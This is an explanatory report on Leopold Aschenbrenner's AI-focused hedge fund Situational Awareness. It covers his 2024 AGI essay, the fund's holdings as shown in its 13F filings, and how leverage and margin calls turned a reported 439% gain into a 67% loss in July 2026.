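# The July 2026 collapse of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund and its return to investing

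## Aschenbrenner, his 2024 essay and the fund he founded

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in San Francisco in 2024. The fund, a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions, invests on his forecast that AI will advance very quickly. It reported a gain of 439% for the first half of 2026, when it held shares of companies that supply AI developers with chips, data centers and power. It had borrowed heavily to buy them. When the shares fell in July, its lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold nearly all its listed shares, reportedly to Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) described a letter in which Aschenbrenner said the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year.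 At those rates, $100 invested at New Year would have grown to $539 by the end of June and then fallen to about $178. Days later the fund put $400 million into an unlisted company, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. By November Aschenbrenner was exploring a rebuild that would include trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

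### From Columbia to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, the son of two doctors, and entered Columbia University at 15. He majored in mathematics, statistics and economics and graduated as valedictorian at 19. According to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025), he won a grant at 17 from the economist Tyler Cowen, who called him an economics prodigy. Cowen also talked him out of graduate school, according to a June 2024 interview Aschenbrenner gave to his friend Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster (Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*). The four-and-a-half-hour interview is the fullest account he has given of his career.

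In early 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a charitable foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Four people there planned to give away billions of dollars. FTX collapsed in a fraud that November, and so did the foundation. Goldman found no evidence that anyone at the foundation knew the money was stolen. Aschenbrenner told Patel he had known that Bankman-Fried was "extremely risk-taking", and that people, including himself, too easily excuse such traits in a successful chief executive.

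In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The standard method at the time was to train a model on human ratings of its answers. This stops working once the raters can no longer judge the output, for instance when a model writes a million lines of code.

OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking. He told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential in it, he said, it cited a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) by 2027 or 2028. He attributed his firing to a memo he had written calling OpenAI's defenses against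 foreign theft badly inadequate, which he shared with members of the board after a security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it and later told him that the warning was why he was being fired instead of merely cautioned. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the issues he had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work, as NDTV reported. His account is much more detailed than OpenAI's, but it is still one party's recollection.

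### The argument of the 2024 essay

Two months after the dismissal, he published a 165-page series of essays online, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024). Because the fund has the same name, this report calls the series "the 2024 essay".

The essay's forecast begins with two growth rates in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had been growing about threefold a year. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, gave roughly another threefold gain a year. Together, the two rates multiply "effective" computing power about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The essay's headline figure is higher, at 100,000-fold, which requires the high end of its range for one of the two rates.

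Aschenbrenner next adds what he calls "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, room to reason and the ability to work through long tasks, so that a chatbot becomes more like a remote colleague. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. This is the least firm step in the argument, because computing power can be measured but the school ages are an analogy that the essay itself calls highly imperfect. He also conceded that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress could stall if they found no way around the shortage.

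If AI can do AI research, the forecast speeds up. Hundreds of millions of copies could work in parallel and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would carry AI from human level to superintelligence, far beyond any person. Other chapters dealt with theft of AI secrets, competition with China and a US government AGI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028. (By May 2026 most of the technical and infrastructure predictions were holding up and most of the political prescriptions were not, by the count of Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.)

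The important chapter for an investor is *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, which works out the physical goods that the growth rates would require. It gives the following rough estimates for the largest single training cluster, counted in H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power | Comparable electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
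| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | over 20% of US production |

Electricity looked like the tightest constraint, since total US generation had grown barely 5% in a decade. For chips, the near-term shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and the specialized packaging that joins memory to processors. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, assuming revenue would keep justifying the next round. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He projected that if revenue kept doubling every six months, a single large company would reach $100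 billion a year by mid-2026. The projection rested on two data points, and he acknowledged that he was extrapolating "very naively".

Aschenbrenner also claimed in the essay that barely anyone was "pricing all this in". A share price already reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a fund profits from a forecast about AI only if it is right before other investors are and holds its positions until they agree. He told Patel that the order and timing of the bets were critical, and gave the example of two chip companies. AI had made up only a couple of percent of sales at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, so a doubling of AI demand hardly moved the total. At Nvidia, AI was a large fraction of the business, and the same doubling transformed the company. By mid-2024 he thought the opportunity was spreading to memory, packaging and utilities.

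### Founding the fund

He announced the investment firm along with the essay. One motive was money. He told Patel that if the market priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". He also wanted independence, because most people who saw AI progress clearly worked inside the AI companies and could not talk freely. One investor asked him why he had not chosen venture capital, which buys stakes in startups. The investor told Goldman that Aschenbrenner thought AGI's effect on the economy would be so large that it could be captured only in the world's most liquid markets.

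Patel cited Peter Thiel's hedge fund as a precedent, saying people had described it as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said he would try to build the same thing. He also said that Thiel's fund "blew up" and that the case against his own was that it was too theoretical. A little later he said that not blowing up was "task number one and two".

The early backers were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both held AI posts at Meta by March 2026, when Fortune wrote about the fund. Stanciuc put the money from these and other backers at roughly $225 million. No filing confirms that figure, but it is plausible. The fund's first disclosure of US-listed holdings, for the end of 2024, totaled $254.8 million, according to kiankyars (2026), a blogger who reconstructed the fund's history from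 its regulatory filings.

By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors. The Currency's *The investing heavyweights that backed Situational Awareness before it blew up* lists among them Dan Sundheim, who founded the hedge fund D1 Capital Partners, and Feroz Dewan, once head of public equities at Tiger Global. A spokesperson had told Goldman in 2025 that institutions and endowments had also invested. According to Bao Yilong on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, The Wall Street Journal later found that the money came mainly from rich individuals and that institutions had generally stayed away because Aschenbrenner had no investment record.

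Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster well known among AI safety researchers, became director of research. He had worked at Clarium Capital, the Thiel hedge fund that Aschenbrenner had just used as a warning. A 2025 filing also lists him as co-portfolio manager, and kiankyars found that he owned 25% to 50% of the management company, while Aschenbrenner owned 50% to 75%. Fintool's *Situational Awareness LP*, a profile from around mid-2025, counted about four employees at the fund, and TMTPost, citing regulatory filings, reported about eight at the end of that year.

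Accounts of when the fund started differ because they date different events. The management company was formed in Delaware on May 6, 2024, weeks after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. (Some former colleagues suspected that he had prepared the fund while still at OpenAI; the date neither supports nor rules out that suspicion.) Situational Awareness lists September 2024 as its founding month on its website. On September 23, the main fund notified the US securities regulator that it was offering stakes to investors but had not sold any. A later amendment dates the first sale to November 1, 2024, the same day the fund's first audit period began, so November is the best date for when it began operating. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gives a July 2024 launch, which matches none of these filings.

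### How a hedge fund works

The investors own the fund, and a separate management company runs it for a fee. Hedge fund managers traditionally take 2% of the assets each year and 20% of the profit. If a $100 million fund gains 50%, the manager collects $2 million and then a fifth of the remaining $48 million, or $9.6 million, which leaves investors with a net return of 38.4%. The manager would still collect the 2% if the fund lost half its value, so it matters whether managers keep their own savings in the fund. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his savings there, although by March 2026 the management company and people connected with it owned only about 4% of the fund.

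A fund with a long position owns the asset. If it buys a share at $100 and sells at $120, it makes $20. A short position is a bet that the price will fall. The fund borrows a share, sells it for $100 and must later buy one back to return it. If the price drops to $80, the fund makes $20, but if it climbs to $150, the fund loses $50, and there is no limit to how high the price can go. Situational Awareness used both, taking long positions in companies likely to benefit from AI and short positions in companies that AI might hurt.

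Options give similar exposure for less money. Say a call option costs $5 and gives its owner the right to buy a share at $100 until a set date. If the share rises to $130, the right is worth $30 and the owner's profit is $25, five times the stake. If the share is at or below $100 on the last day, the owner loses the $5. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. A fund can hold puts as a bet that a share will fall or as insurance on shares it owns.

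Most hedge funds use a prime broker, a bank that holds the fund's securities and lends against them. A fund with $100 million of its own might borrow $50 million from its prime broker to buy $150 million of shares. The bank keeps the shares as security and can demand more cash or collateral if they lose value. In March 2026 Situational Awareness listed Goldman Sachs and Bank of America's securities arm as its prime brokers.

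In that example the fund has $150 million of positions and $100 million of fund equity, which is what would be left for investors if it sold everything and repaid the bank. Either number might appear in a headline as the fund's "size". The fund's regulatory filing of March 2026 showed a gross figure of $9.28 billion, before subtracting debts. For the peak, Stanciuc reported assets above $20 billion, while Son, citing people with knowledge of the situation, reported $45 billion in early July and around $10 billion at the end of the month. Calculating fund equity from any of these figures would require knowing what the fund owed at the time.

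## What the fund owned and how it gained 439% in six months

The 2024 essay predicted that AI developers would run short of electricity, memory and places to put their chips. In a shortage, companies that already own what is scarce can charge more until competitors finish new factories or power plants. Situational Awareness therefore mostly bought stock in AI developers' suppliers rather than in the developers themselves, though it also held a large private stake in Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, described the fund as betting on electricity generation and computing capacity.

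Most of what outsiders know about these trades comes from 13F filings, in which large investment managers in the US report the number and value of their US-listed shares and certain options at the end of each quarter. Situational Awareness started with six companies at the end of 2024: a chip designer, three electricity producers and two suppliers of cooling equipment. A year later it reported 29 positions.

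The table shows the fund's main shareholdings in December and March, excluding options. The December figures come from kiankyars and the March figures from DaveManuel.com's *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The prices are calculated from these figures.

| Company | Business | Stake, Dec. 31, 2025 | Stake, March 31, 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | flash memory | $250 million | $724 million | $237 to $635 |
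| Bloom Energy | fuel cells | $876 million | $879 million | $87 to $135 |
| CoreWeave | rented AI computing | $437 million | $556 million | $72 to $77 |
| IREN | former crypto miner | $329 million | $401 million | $38 to $34 |
| Core Scientific | former crypto miner | $419 million | $389 million | $15 to $15 |
| Applied Digital | former crypto host | $278 million | $320 million | $25 to $24 |

### The trades, group by group

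The fund's best returns came from memory. SanDisk makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and AI developers need a lot of it to store training data and saved copies of their models. The fund first reported the stock at the end of September 2025, when it held 115,000 shares worth about $112 each. By New Year it held 1.05 million shares. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the price reached $2,273.73 on June 30, 2026, which is more than nine times the New Year price. If the fund kept its New Year shares until then, they alone gained about $2.1 billion, more than the main fund had raised from all its investors by March.

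Shares of Micron, a US maker of memory chips, rose from about $337 at the end of March to $1,154 at the end of June. The fund greatly increased its stakes in Micron and SanDisk during those three months, and on June 30 the two stakes totaled more than $11 billion of "long exposure". That phrase can include call options, so the fund may not have owned $11 billion of shares. The companies' results explain much of the enthusiasm. Richmond reports that SanDisk's data-center sales grew 437% in its 2026 fiscal year, and that Micron's gross margin reached 84.9%, so it kept about 85 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs.

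The third memory company was SK Hynix of South Korea. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) names it as a leading cause of the July losses but doesn't give the size of the position. 13F filings generally don't include foreign shares, and SK Hynix listed in the US only on July 10. Situational Awareness was an anchor investor in that $27 billion offering, according to *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* (bitfinance).

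CoreWeave buys AI chips, installs them in data centers and rents out the computing. Its appeal was that AI developers who could not build data centers fast enough would have to rent. The trade went badly at first, as the shares fell from about $137 at the end of September 2025 to $72 at the end of December. The filings show that the fund added two million shares over those three months and ended December with call options on 10.8 million more. The stock then rose only 8% by the end of March, so any large contribution to the 439% gain must have come later. Faber also counted Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing, among the largest holdings at the end of the first quarter. He probably had the date wrong, because Nebius first appears in the June 30 filing.

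The fund first invested in conventional electricity producers. It owned Vistra from 2024, and the shares rose from about $138 at the end of that year to $194 by mid-2025. It later sold Vistra and bought Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate power at the data center, so a customer does not have to wait for a grid connection. Bloom's shares rose 56% in the first quarter of 2026. The fund sold more than a third of its Bloom shares during the quarter, but its remaining stake was worth $879 million, the same as at the start of the quarter.

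Bitcoin miners were attractive because they already owned sites with large power supplies, which they could convert for AI computing. On March 31, 2026, the fund held about $1.4 billion of shares in eight such companies. Their big gains came in 2025, when IREN, for example, rose from about $6 at the end of March to $38 at New Year. In the first quarter of 2026, the larger ones were flat or down, and the fund bought more of most of them.

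The bets against software companies rested on the other half of the forecast. Subscription software companies charge customers for each employee who uses the software, and AI could do some of those employees' work or let customers build their own tools. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) describes the reasoning as a prediction that AI would cut into these companies' margins. Faber named Adobe as one target, again without giving a size. Short positions do not appear on a 13F, so the size of these bets and what they earned before July are mostly guesswork. The only visible part is a put option on Infosys, an Indian technology-services company, listed at $8.9 million at New Year and $6.8 million in March. If the put covered the same number of shares on both dates, Infosys had fallen by about a quarter and the put had gained.

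### What the 13F totals measured

The fund reported $5.52 billion of holdings at the end of 2025, $13.68 billion on March 31, 2026 and $20.24 billion on June 30. Many headlines mistook these totals for the size of the fund.

The main reason is that a manager must report an option on the form at the value of the shares it covers, regardless of what the option cost. On March 31 the fund held puts on 1,727,700 Micron shares. With Micron at $337 a share, the filing listed the puts at $583 million. If the fund had paid $20 per share for the right to sell, it would have spent about $35 million and could not have lost more than that on the puts.

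Under the rule, a put's listed value rises with the share price. If the fund had still held the same Micron puts on June 30, their listed value would have grown to almost $2 billion, even though the right to sell at a price near the March level would have been close to worthless.

Separating shares from options shows more clearly how the portfolio changed. The figures through 2025 come from kiankyars, and the split for March 2026 comes from Arkolith, a data service.

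| Quarter's end | Shares | Calls | Puts | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.25 billion | none | none | $0.25 billion |
| March 2025 | $0.55 billion | $0.46 billion | none | $1.01 billion |
| June 2025 | $1.10 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.57 billion | $2.12 billion |
| September 2025 | $2.24 billion | $1.01 billion | $0.89 billion | $4.14 billion |
| December 2025 | $3.91 billion | $1.59 billion | $0.01 billion | $5.52 billion |
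| March 2026 | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $8.46 billion | $13.68 billion |

In the first quarter of 2026 the reported total rose by 148%, nearly all of it from new puts, while the value of the shares hardly changed. The largest put position, listed at $2.04 billion, covered a broad exchange-traded fund of chip stocks. Others covered Nvidia ($1.57 billion), the cloud company Oracle ($1.07 billion) and the chip designers Broadcom ($1.01 billion) and AMD ($969 million).

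DaveManuel.com is wrong to attribute about a third of the quarter's growth to new money from investors and the rest to rising prices. A third of the $8.2 billion increase would be about $2.7 billion, and the main fund had raised only $1.76 billion in total by March 10.

A 13F also omits most swaps, private holdings and cash. The $3.9 billion of shares at the end of 2025 was about 42% of the $9.28 billion in gross assets the fund reported in its March 2026 regulatory filing. None of these totals subtracts what the fund owed.

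### The puts, and the investors who copied the filings

The March filing became public on May 18. By then Aschenbrenner had a large following among investors, who, as Son reported, searched his filings for stocks to buy. DaveManuel.com repeats an anecdote from Fortune in which analysts at a technology fund held off selling during a market scare because one of them said, "Leopold says it's fine." The puts in the filing alarmed these investors. One analyst wrote on X that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top."

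The puts could also have been insurance on the fund's own holdings, which would probably fall along with chip stocks. DaveManuel.com favors this explanation and adds that chip makers' share prices already reflected much of the AI boom, while those of power and hosting companies did not. The fund held both calls and puts on Micron and TSMC, a combination that can profit from a large move in either direction. Without the purchase prices, outsiders could not tell how much of the position was insurance and how much was a bet.

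The filing was seven weeks out of date when it became public. Chip stocks had rallied sharply since March 31, and Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (2026) warned that the fund might already have reduced, sold or reversed the positions. The fund ended up doing roughly that with Micron. Anyone who copied its Micron puts in May was betting against a stock that was one of the fund's two largest bullish bets by the end of June.

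It is unclear what happened to the rest of the puts between March and July. The form does not include the price paid for an option or the date of a sale, so it is not enough to calculate the loss. Micron puts bought in the first quarter almost certainly lost money if the fund held them through the spring, because the stock more than tripled. The fund's 439% gain is what remained after subtracting any losses on the puts.

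Copying only the shares would have worked better for a while. Equibles' *Situational Awareness Partners LP* (2026) estimates that a portfolio of the reported shares, without the options, gained 13.9% between May and June 2026, though it fell 16% from its peak at one point. A fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 2.1% over the same period. Situational Awareness itself did far better in June, so its copiers were missing most of what produced its return: the latest trades, the foreign shares, the options and the borrowed money. Misreadings continued after the collapse, and in November Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, took the falling totals to mean that the fund had lost 92% of its value that year.

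### How the returns add up

The fund's return figures come from its letters and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, since 13F filings don't include returns. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* reports that the fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, against 6% for the S&P 500. In 2026, the fund's net return was 270% through May, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Oninvest's *The 24-year-old AI Nostradamus fund is up 270%* (2026). The 439% figure through June comes from a letter Aschenbrenner sent to investors on July 24, according to Brown's *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (2026).

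If both 2026 figures are right, the fund gained 46% in June alone. An investor with $100 at New Year would have had $370 at the end of May and $539 at the end of June, so almost two-fifths of the half-year's profit came in June.

Press reports of the return since launch vary more. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, citing the Journal's June report, gives "more than 1,000%", and Long Yue (2026), on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, gives more than 2,000%. Both figures can be checked against the compounded returns for shorter periods. A gain of 47% turns $100 into $147, and a further 439% turns that into $792, for a total return of 692%. This total leaves out the last two months of 2024 and the second half of 2025.

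A return of 1,000% by the end of May would have turned $100 into $1,100. Since the fund gained 270% between New Year and the end of May, the investor would have had $297 at New Year, so the fund must have roughly doubled investors' money in the eight missing months. That seems plausible, given that IREN and Applied Digital both more than doubled in the second half of 2025. The 439% gain through the end of June would have turned the $297 into about $1,600, a return of 1,500%.

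To reach 2,000% by the end of June, the fund would have had to multiply investors' money by about 2.65 in the missing months instead of doubling it. This is possible, especially with options and borrowing, but Long Yue attributes the 2,000% figure only to unspecified reports. The two figures don't contradict each other, because both are minimums and they appear to have different end dates. The claim of at least 1,500% through June is better supported.

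Most of the money in the fund earned far less than that. The main fund had raised $998 million by September 8, 2025 and $1.76 billion by March 10, 2026, so more than two-fifths of the money came in after the 47% half-year. New money explains a good part of the portfolio's growth in 2025, but returns mattered much more in 2026. Even if the whole $1.76 billion had been in the fund at the start of 2026 with no earlier gains, a 439% gain would have turned it into $9.5 billion, including $7.7 billion of profit. The true sum depends on earlier gains, withdrawals and any money that arrived in the spring.

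The 439% return is also uncertain because it comes from the manager's own letter. The fund's first audit covered only the period up to December 31, 2025. An unknown part of the 2026 gain may have come from raising the estimated value of private holdings.

### Luck or skill

People were arguing about Aschenbrenner's ability well before the biggest gains. *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Fortune, October 2025) reported that admirers considered him "a rare genius", while critics, including several former OpenAI colleagues, considered him "a lucky novice" with no record in finance.

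Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, makes the most precise case for luck. He uses a formula that John Kelly, a Bell Labs scientist, published in 1956 for how much to bet when the odds are in one's favor. Betting too little wastes the advantage, but betting too much also slows growth, because recovering from a large loss takes an even larger gain. An investor who loses 50% needs a 100% gain to get back to even.

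Under Kelly's rule, the best leverage is a portfolio's expected yearly return above cash divided by the square of its volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns swing. Brown assumes volatility of 50% and, very generously, that Aschenbrenner can expect to beat cash by 40 percentage points a year. The best leverage is then 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6 times, and the fastest growth such a fund can expect is 17% in half a year. Results vary widely, so the fund would double in six months about once every three years and triple about once a decade, but it would gain 439% less than once a century. Brown concludes that nobody achieves such a gain by being smart, and that lucky people who bet too much are far more common than people who are both skilled and lucky.

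The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed advantage of 40% a year. If the true advantage had been 100% a year, Kelly's rule would give leverage of 4 times, and a half-year gain of 439% or more would happen about one time in three. Brown would presumably reply that no investor can know of an advantage that large in advance. That is surely true of most markets, but it is less certain for a half-year in which SanDisk's stock rose more than ninefold. An investor who owned only SanDisk, without borrowing, would have beaten Situational Awareness. The calculation shows that the 439% gain is not evidence of repeatable skill, but it doesn't rule out that Aschenbrenner had good reason to expect a boom in memory chips.

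Selection also makes the gain weaker evidence of skill. Among several hundred similar funds, at least one will have a once-in-a-century result in most years, and reporters will write about that fund. The number of funds making bets this concentrated is unknown, but the winner would have looked prescient even if it had only been lucky.

The best evidence of skill predates the returns. The 2024 essay came out months before the fund owned anything, and its technical and infrastructure predictions had mostly held up by Dubach's count. The fund's early filings also match the essay. It bought electricity producers in 2024 and former miners in early 2025, and it owned some SanDisk before the price rose twentyfold. Someone picking fashionable AI stocks at random would more likely have bought Nvidia and Microsoft.

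Yet a correct forecast did not always make money. Dubach's list of dated calls includes the essay's prediction that natural gas from the Marcellus shale, a rock formation in the eastern US, would power data centers. The fund owned shares in EQT, a large Marcellus gas producer, from early 2025. They were worth about $53 each at the end of March that year and about $54 at the end of December, and the fund sold them soon afterward. CoreWeave's share price nearly halved in three months while demand for AI computing kept growing. The chip puts, whatever their purpose, came just before a strong rally in chip stocks.

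The winning trades are also closer to one success than to many separate ones, because memory, power, rented computing and former mining sites all depended on AI developers continuing to increase their spending. The bets against software largely did too. The fund's record, only 20 months long by June 2026, is too short to show how the strategy would do when that spending disappointed investors.

The forecast seems to have given Aschenbrenner an advantage in choosing industries, and some of his choices within them were early and unusual. The size of the gain is much weaker evidence of ability, because so much of it came from a sudden rise in memory stocks over a few months. A fairer test would compare the fund with a plain basket of AI suppliers bought with the same amount of borrowed money, but that would require the fund's monthly leverage, which it has kept private.

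## How borrowing multiplied the gains and the losses

Leverage (L) is the total value of an investor's positions divided by the equity behind them. An investor with $100 of equity and leverage of 4 times owns $400 of shares and owes $300. If the shares rise 10%, they are worth $440, the debt is still $300, and the equity has grown 40% to $140. A 10% fall would instead cut the equity to $60. A price change of r changes equity by about L times r, so a fall of 1/L wipes out the equity, which is a fall of 50% at 2 times leverage and 25% at 4 times.

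The formula is approximate because it leaves out interest. At 6% a year, a $300 loan costs $18, so the investor with $100 of equity loses 18% in a year when prices don't move.

Leverage also changes as prices move. After the 10% rise it is 3.1 times ($440 of assets on $140 of equity), and after the 10% fall it is 6 times ($360 on $60). Falling prices therefore make a leveraged fund riskier even if it borrows no more.

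When prices rise, a fund's leverage falls unless the manager borrows more. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in the trading newsletter Moontower, described a believer in the AI boom as someone who borrows more to buy more as the stocks go up. This increases the loss if prices then fall. If shares rise 20% and then fall 20%, they end 4% below where they started. An investor who starts with $100 at 4 times leverage and leaves the loan alone has $180 after the rise and $84 after the fall. One who borrows back up to 4 times after the rise holds $720 of shares on $180 of equity, loses $144 in the fall and ends with $36.

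Situational Awareness greatly increased its Micron and SanDisk stakes in the spring of 2026, while both stocks were rising sharply. It may have borrowed the money or moved it out of other holdings.

### Margin calls

Lenders act well before the equity reaches zero, because they require it to be at least some share, m, of the value of the positions. The examples here use 15% as an illustration, since the fund's terms with its banks are private.

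If the original positions are L times equity, the borrowed share is b = 1 − 1/L. After prices fall by a fraction f, the positions are worth 1 − f of their original value, and the debt is still b of that original value. Equity drops below the required share m of the positions' current value once f exceeds 1 − b/(1 − m).

| Leverage | Borrowed share | Fall that triggers a margin call | Fall that erases the equity |
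|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 61% | 67% |
| 2 times | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% | 22% | 33% |
| 4 times | 75% | 12% | 25% |
| 5 times | 80% | 6% | 20% |

A lender can also raise m. If it raised m from 15% to 25%, an investor at 4 times leverage would be at the limit even if prices hadn't moved.

An investor who gets a margin call can hand over more assets or sell shares to repay part of the loan. Sosnick (2026) points out in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* that a fund that has already borrowed to its limit probably has little free cash, and that its past gains don't help much if it has put them into more shares. The blog Streetwise Professor similarly points out that paper gains aren't cash, and a margin call has to be met in cash.

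A fall in prices can force a leveraged investor to make large sales. An investor who holds $100 of shares at 4 times leverage has borrowed $75. If prices fall 15%, the shares are worth $85 and the equity is $10, or about 12% of the positions. To get back to 15%, the investor must sell $18.33 of shares, about 22% of what is left, and keep only $66.67. Getting back to 4 times leverage would mean selling more than half.

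This assumes the selling doesn't affect the price. If it pushes the price down another 3%, the equity drops from $10 to $8 and the investor must sell about 18% of the remaining shares. Sosnick thinks Situational Awareness was caught in this kind of loop, because its positions were so large and concentrated that selling some of them reduced the value of the collateral for its remaining loans.

Such a loop can ruin an investor whose forecast is right. Moontower puts it this way: anyone who borrows is claiming to be right about the timing and the path as well as the destination. The 2024 essay described a buildout lasting to 2030, but the fund's lenders could revalue its shares every day. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, came close to losing control of that trade when his investors revolted, as Brown recalls. (In September 2026 Situational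 Awareness returned to the market with options it had paid for in full, according to Yang Chen (2026), on Wallstreetcn. An option bought this way can lose its whole price but can't cause a margin call.)

### Margin loans and swaps

With a margin loan, the fund owns the shares and the bank holds them as security. A total return swap gives the fund almost the same gains and losses without it owning the shares. Suppose a fund signs a swap with a bank on $100 million of SK Hynix shares and deposits $25 million as collateral. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. If the shares rise 10%, the bank pays the fund $10 million, and if they fall 10%, the fund pays the bank $10 million. The fund also pays a financing fee, much like interest. The fund's leverage on the trade is 4 times, although it has not formally borrowed anything.

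Swaps are a common way to bet on foreign shares. They can hide the total size of a position from lenders, because each bank sees only its own contracts. This happened with Archegos, an investment firm that failed in 2021.

Situational Awareness had loans to repay. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) describes a barrage of margin calls. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's finding that the fund used the money from Citadel to pay off its lenders.

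The evidence for swaps is weaker because it comes from articles about hedge funds in general. On June 12, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Citigroup, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other brokers had raised the cost of hedge funds' bullish swaps on SK Hynix and Samsung (Tanna, in *Banks curb hedge fund bets on SK Hynix and Samsung*). Some brokers also lowered the limits on how much a fund could hold, according to Hedgeweek's *Prime brokers rein in leveraged AI-chip trades*.

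In March the fund named only Goldman Sachs and Bank of America as prime brokers, but by August a Reuters source also counted JPMorgan and Citigroup among its main lenders, according to Zhang Yaqi (2026), on Wallstreetcn. The two additional banks could have been selling it swaps, or they could have become prime brokers in the spring. Zhang also reports that the Journal described the SK Hynix position as Korean-listed shares, which taken literally means the fund owned them. The fund's use of margin loans is therefore well established, while its use of swaps is plausible but unconfirmed.

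The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenaed several banks in August about the fund's trading. According to Zhang's account of the Reuters report, it was also examining what the fund and its lenders had told each other about leverage. Parmar and colleagues note that such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing and can end without action.

### How much the fund borrowed

Published figures for the fund's leverage look alike but describe different ratios. Son reported leverage of "up to 400%". Roytburg, citing the Journal, wrote that the fund was leveraged three to four times, and explained this as borrowing $3 to $4 for every $1 of capital. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported that the fund borrowed as much as $4 for every $1. The common phrase "four to one" can mean the ratio of positions to equity or of debt to equity.

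| Description | Positions per $1 of equity | Borrowed per $1 of equity | Fall that erases the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| leveraged 3 times | $3 | $2 | 33% |
| leveraged 4 times, or 400% | $4 | $3 | 25% |
| borrowing $3 per $1 | $4 | $3 | 25% |
| borrowing $4 per $1 | $5 | $4 | 20% |

Roytburg's two phrases agree only if "leveraged three times" means $3 of debt per dollar of equity, and most hedge funds don't use the term that way. Someone paraphrasing the claim probably turned a ratio of positions to equity into a ratio of debt to equity. If so, the original claim was most likely $3 to $4 of positions per dollar of equity, and Blockworks' figure is too high.

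A figure of 400% could also be gross exposure, which adds long and short positions together. A fund with $100 of equity, $250 of long positions and $150 of short positions has gross exposure of 400%, but it would lose only $10 if every share price fell 10%.

The reports don't make clear whether "400%" describes the whole fund or only the part that the banks financed. Shortly before the sale to Citadel, about two-thirds of the fund's holdings were long and short positions in listed shares and the rest were private stakes, according to one of Son's sources. Brown argues that no prime broker would lend against private shares like the fund's Anthropic stake, which had no daily price and which the fund couldn't freely sell. Suppose the fund had $100 of listed positions backed by $25 of equity, which is 4 times leverage, and $50 of private stakes with no debt. It would then have $150 of positions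 and $75 of equity, so its overall leverage would be 2 times.

### What the July loss implies

Investors lost 67% in July, according to Aschenbrenner's letter. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) gives a 65% loss for the whole third quarter, which is consistent with the letter if the fund gained about 6% over August and September.

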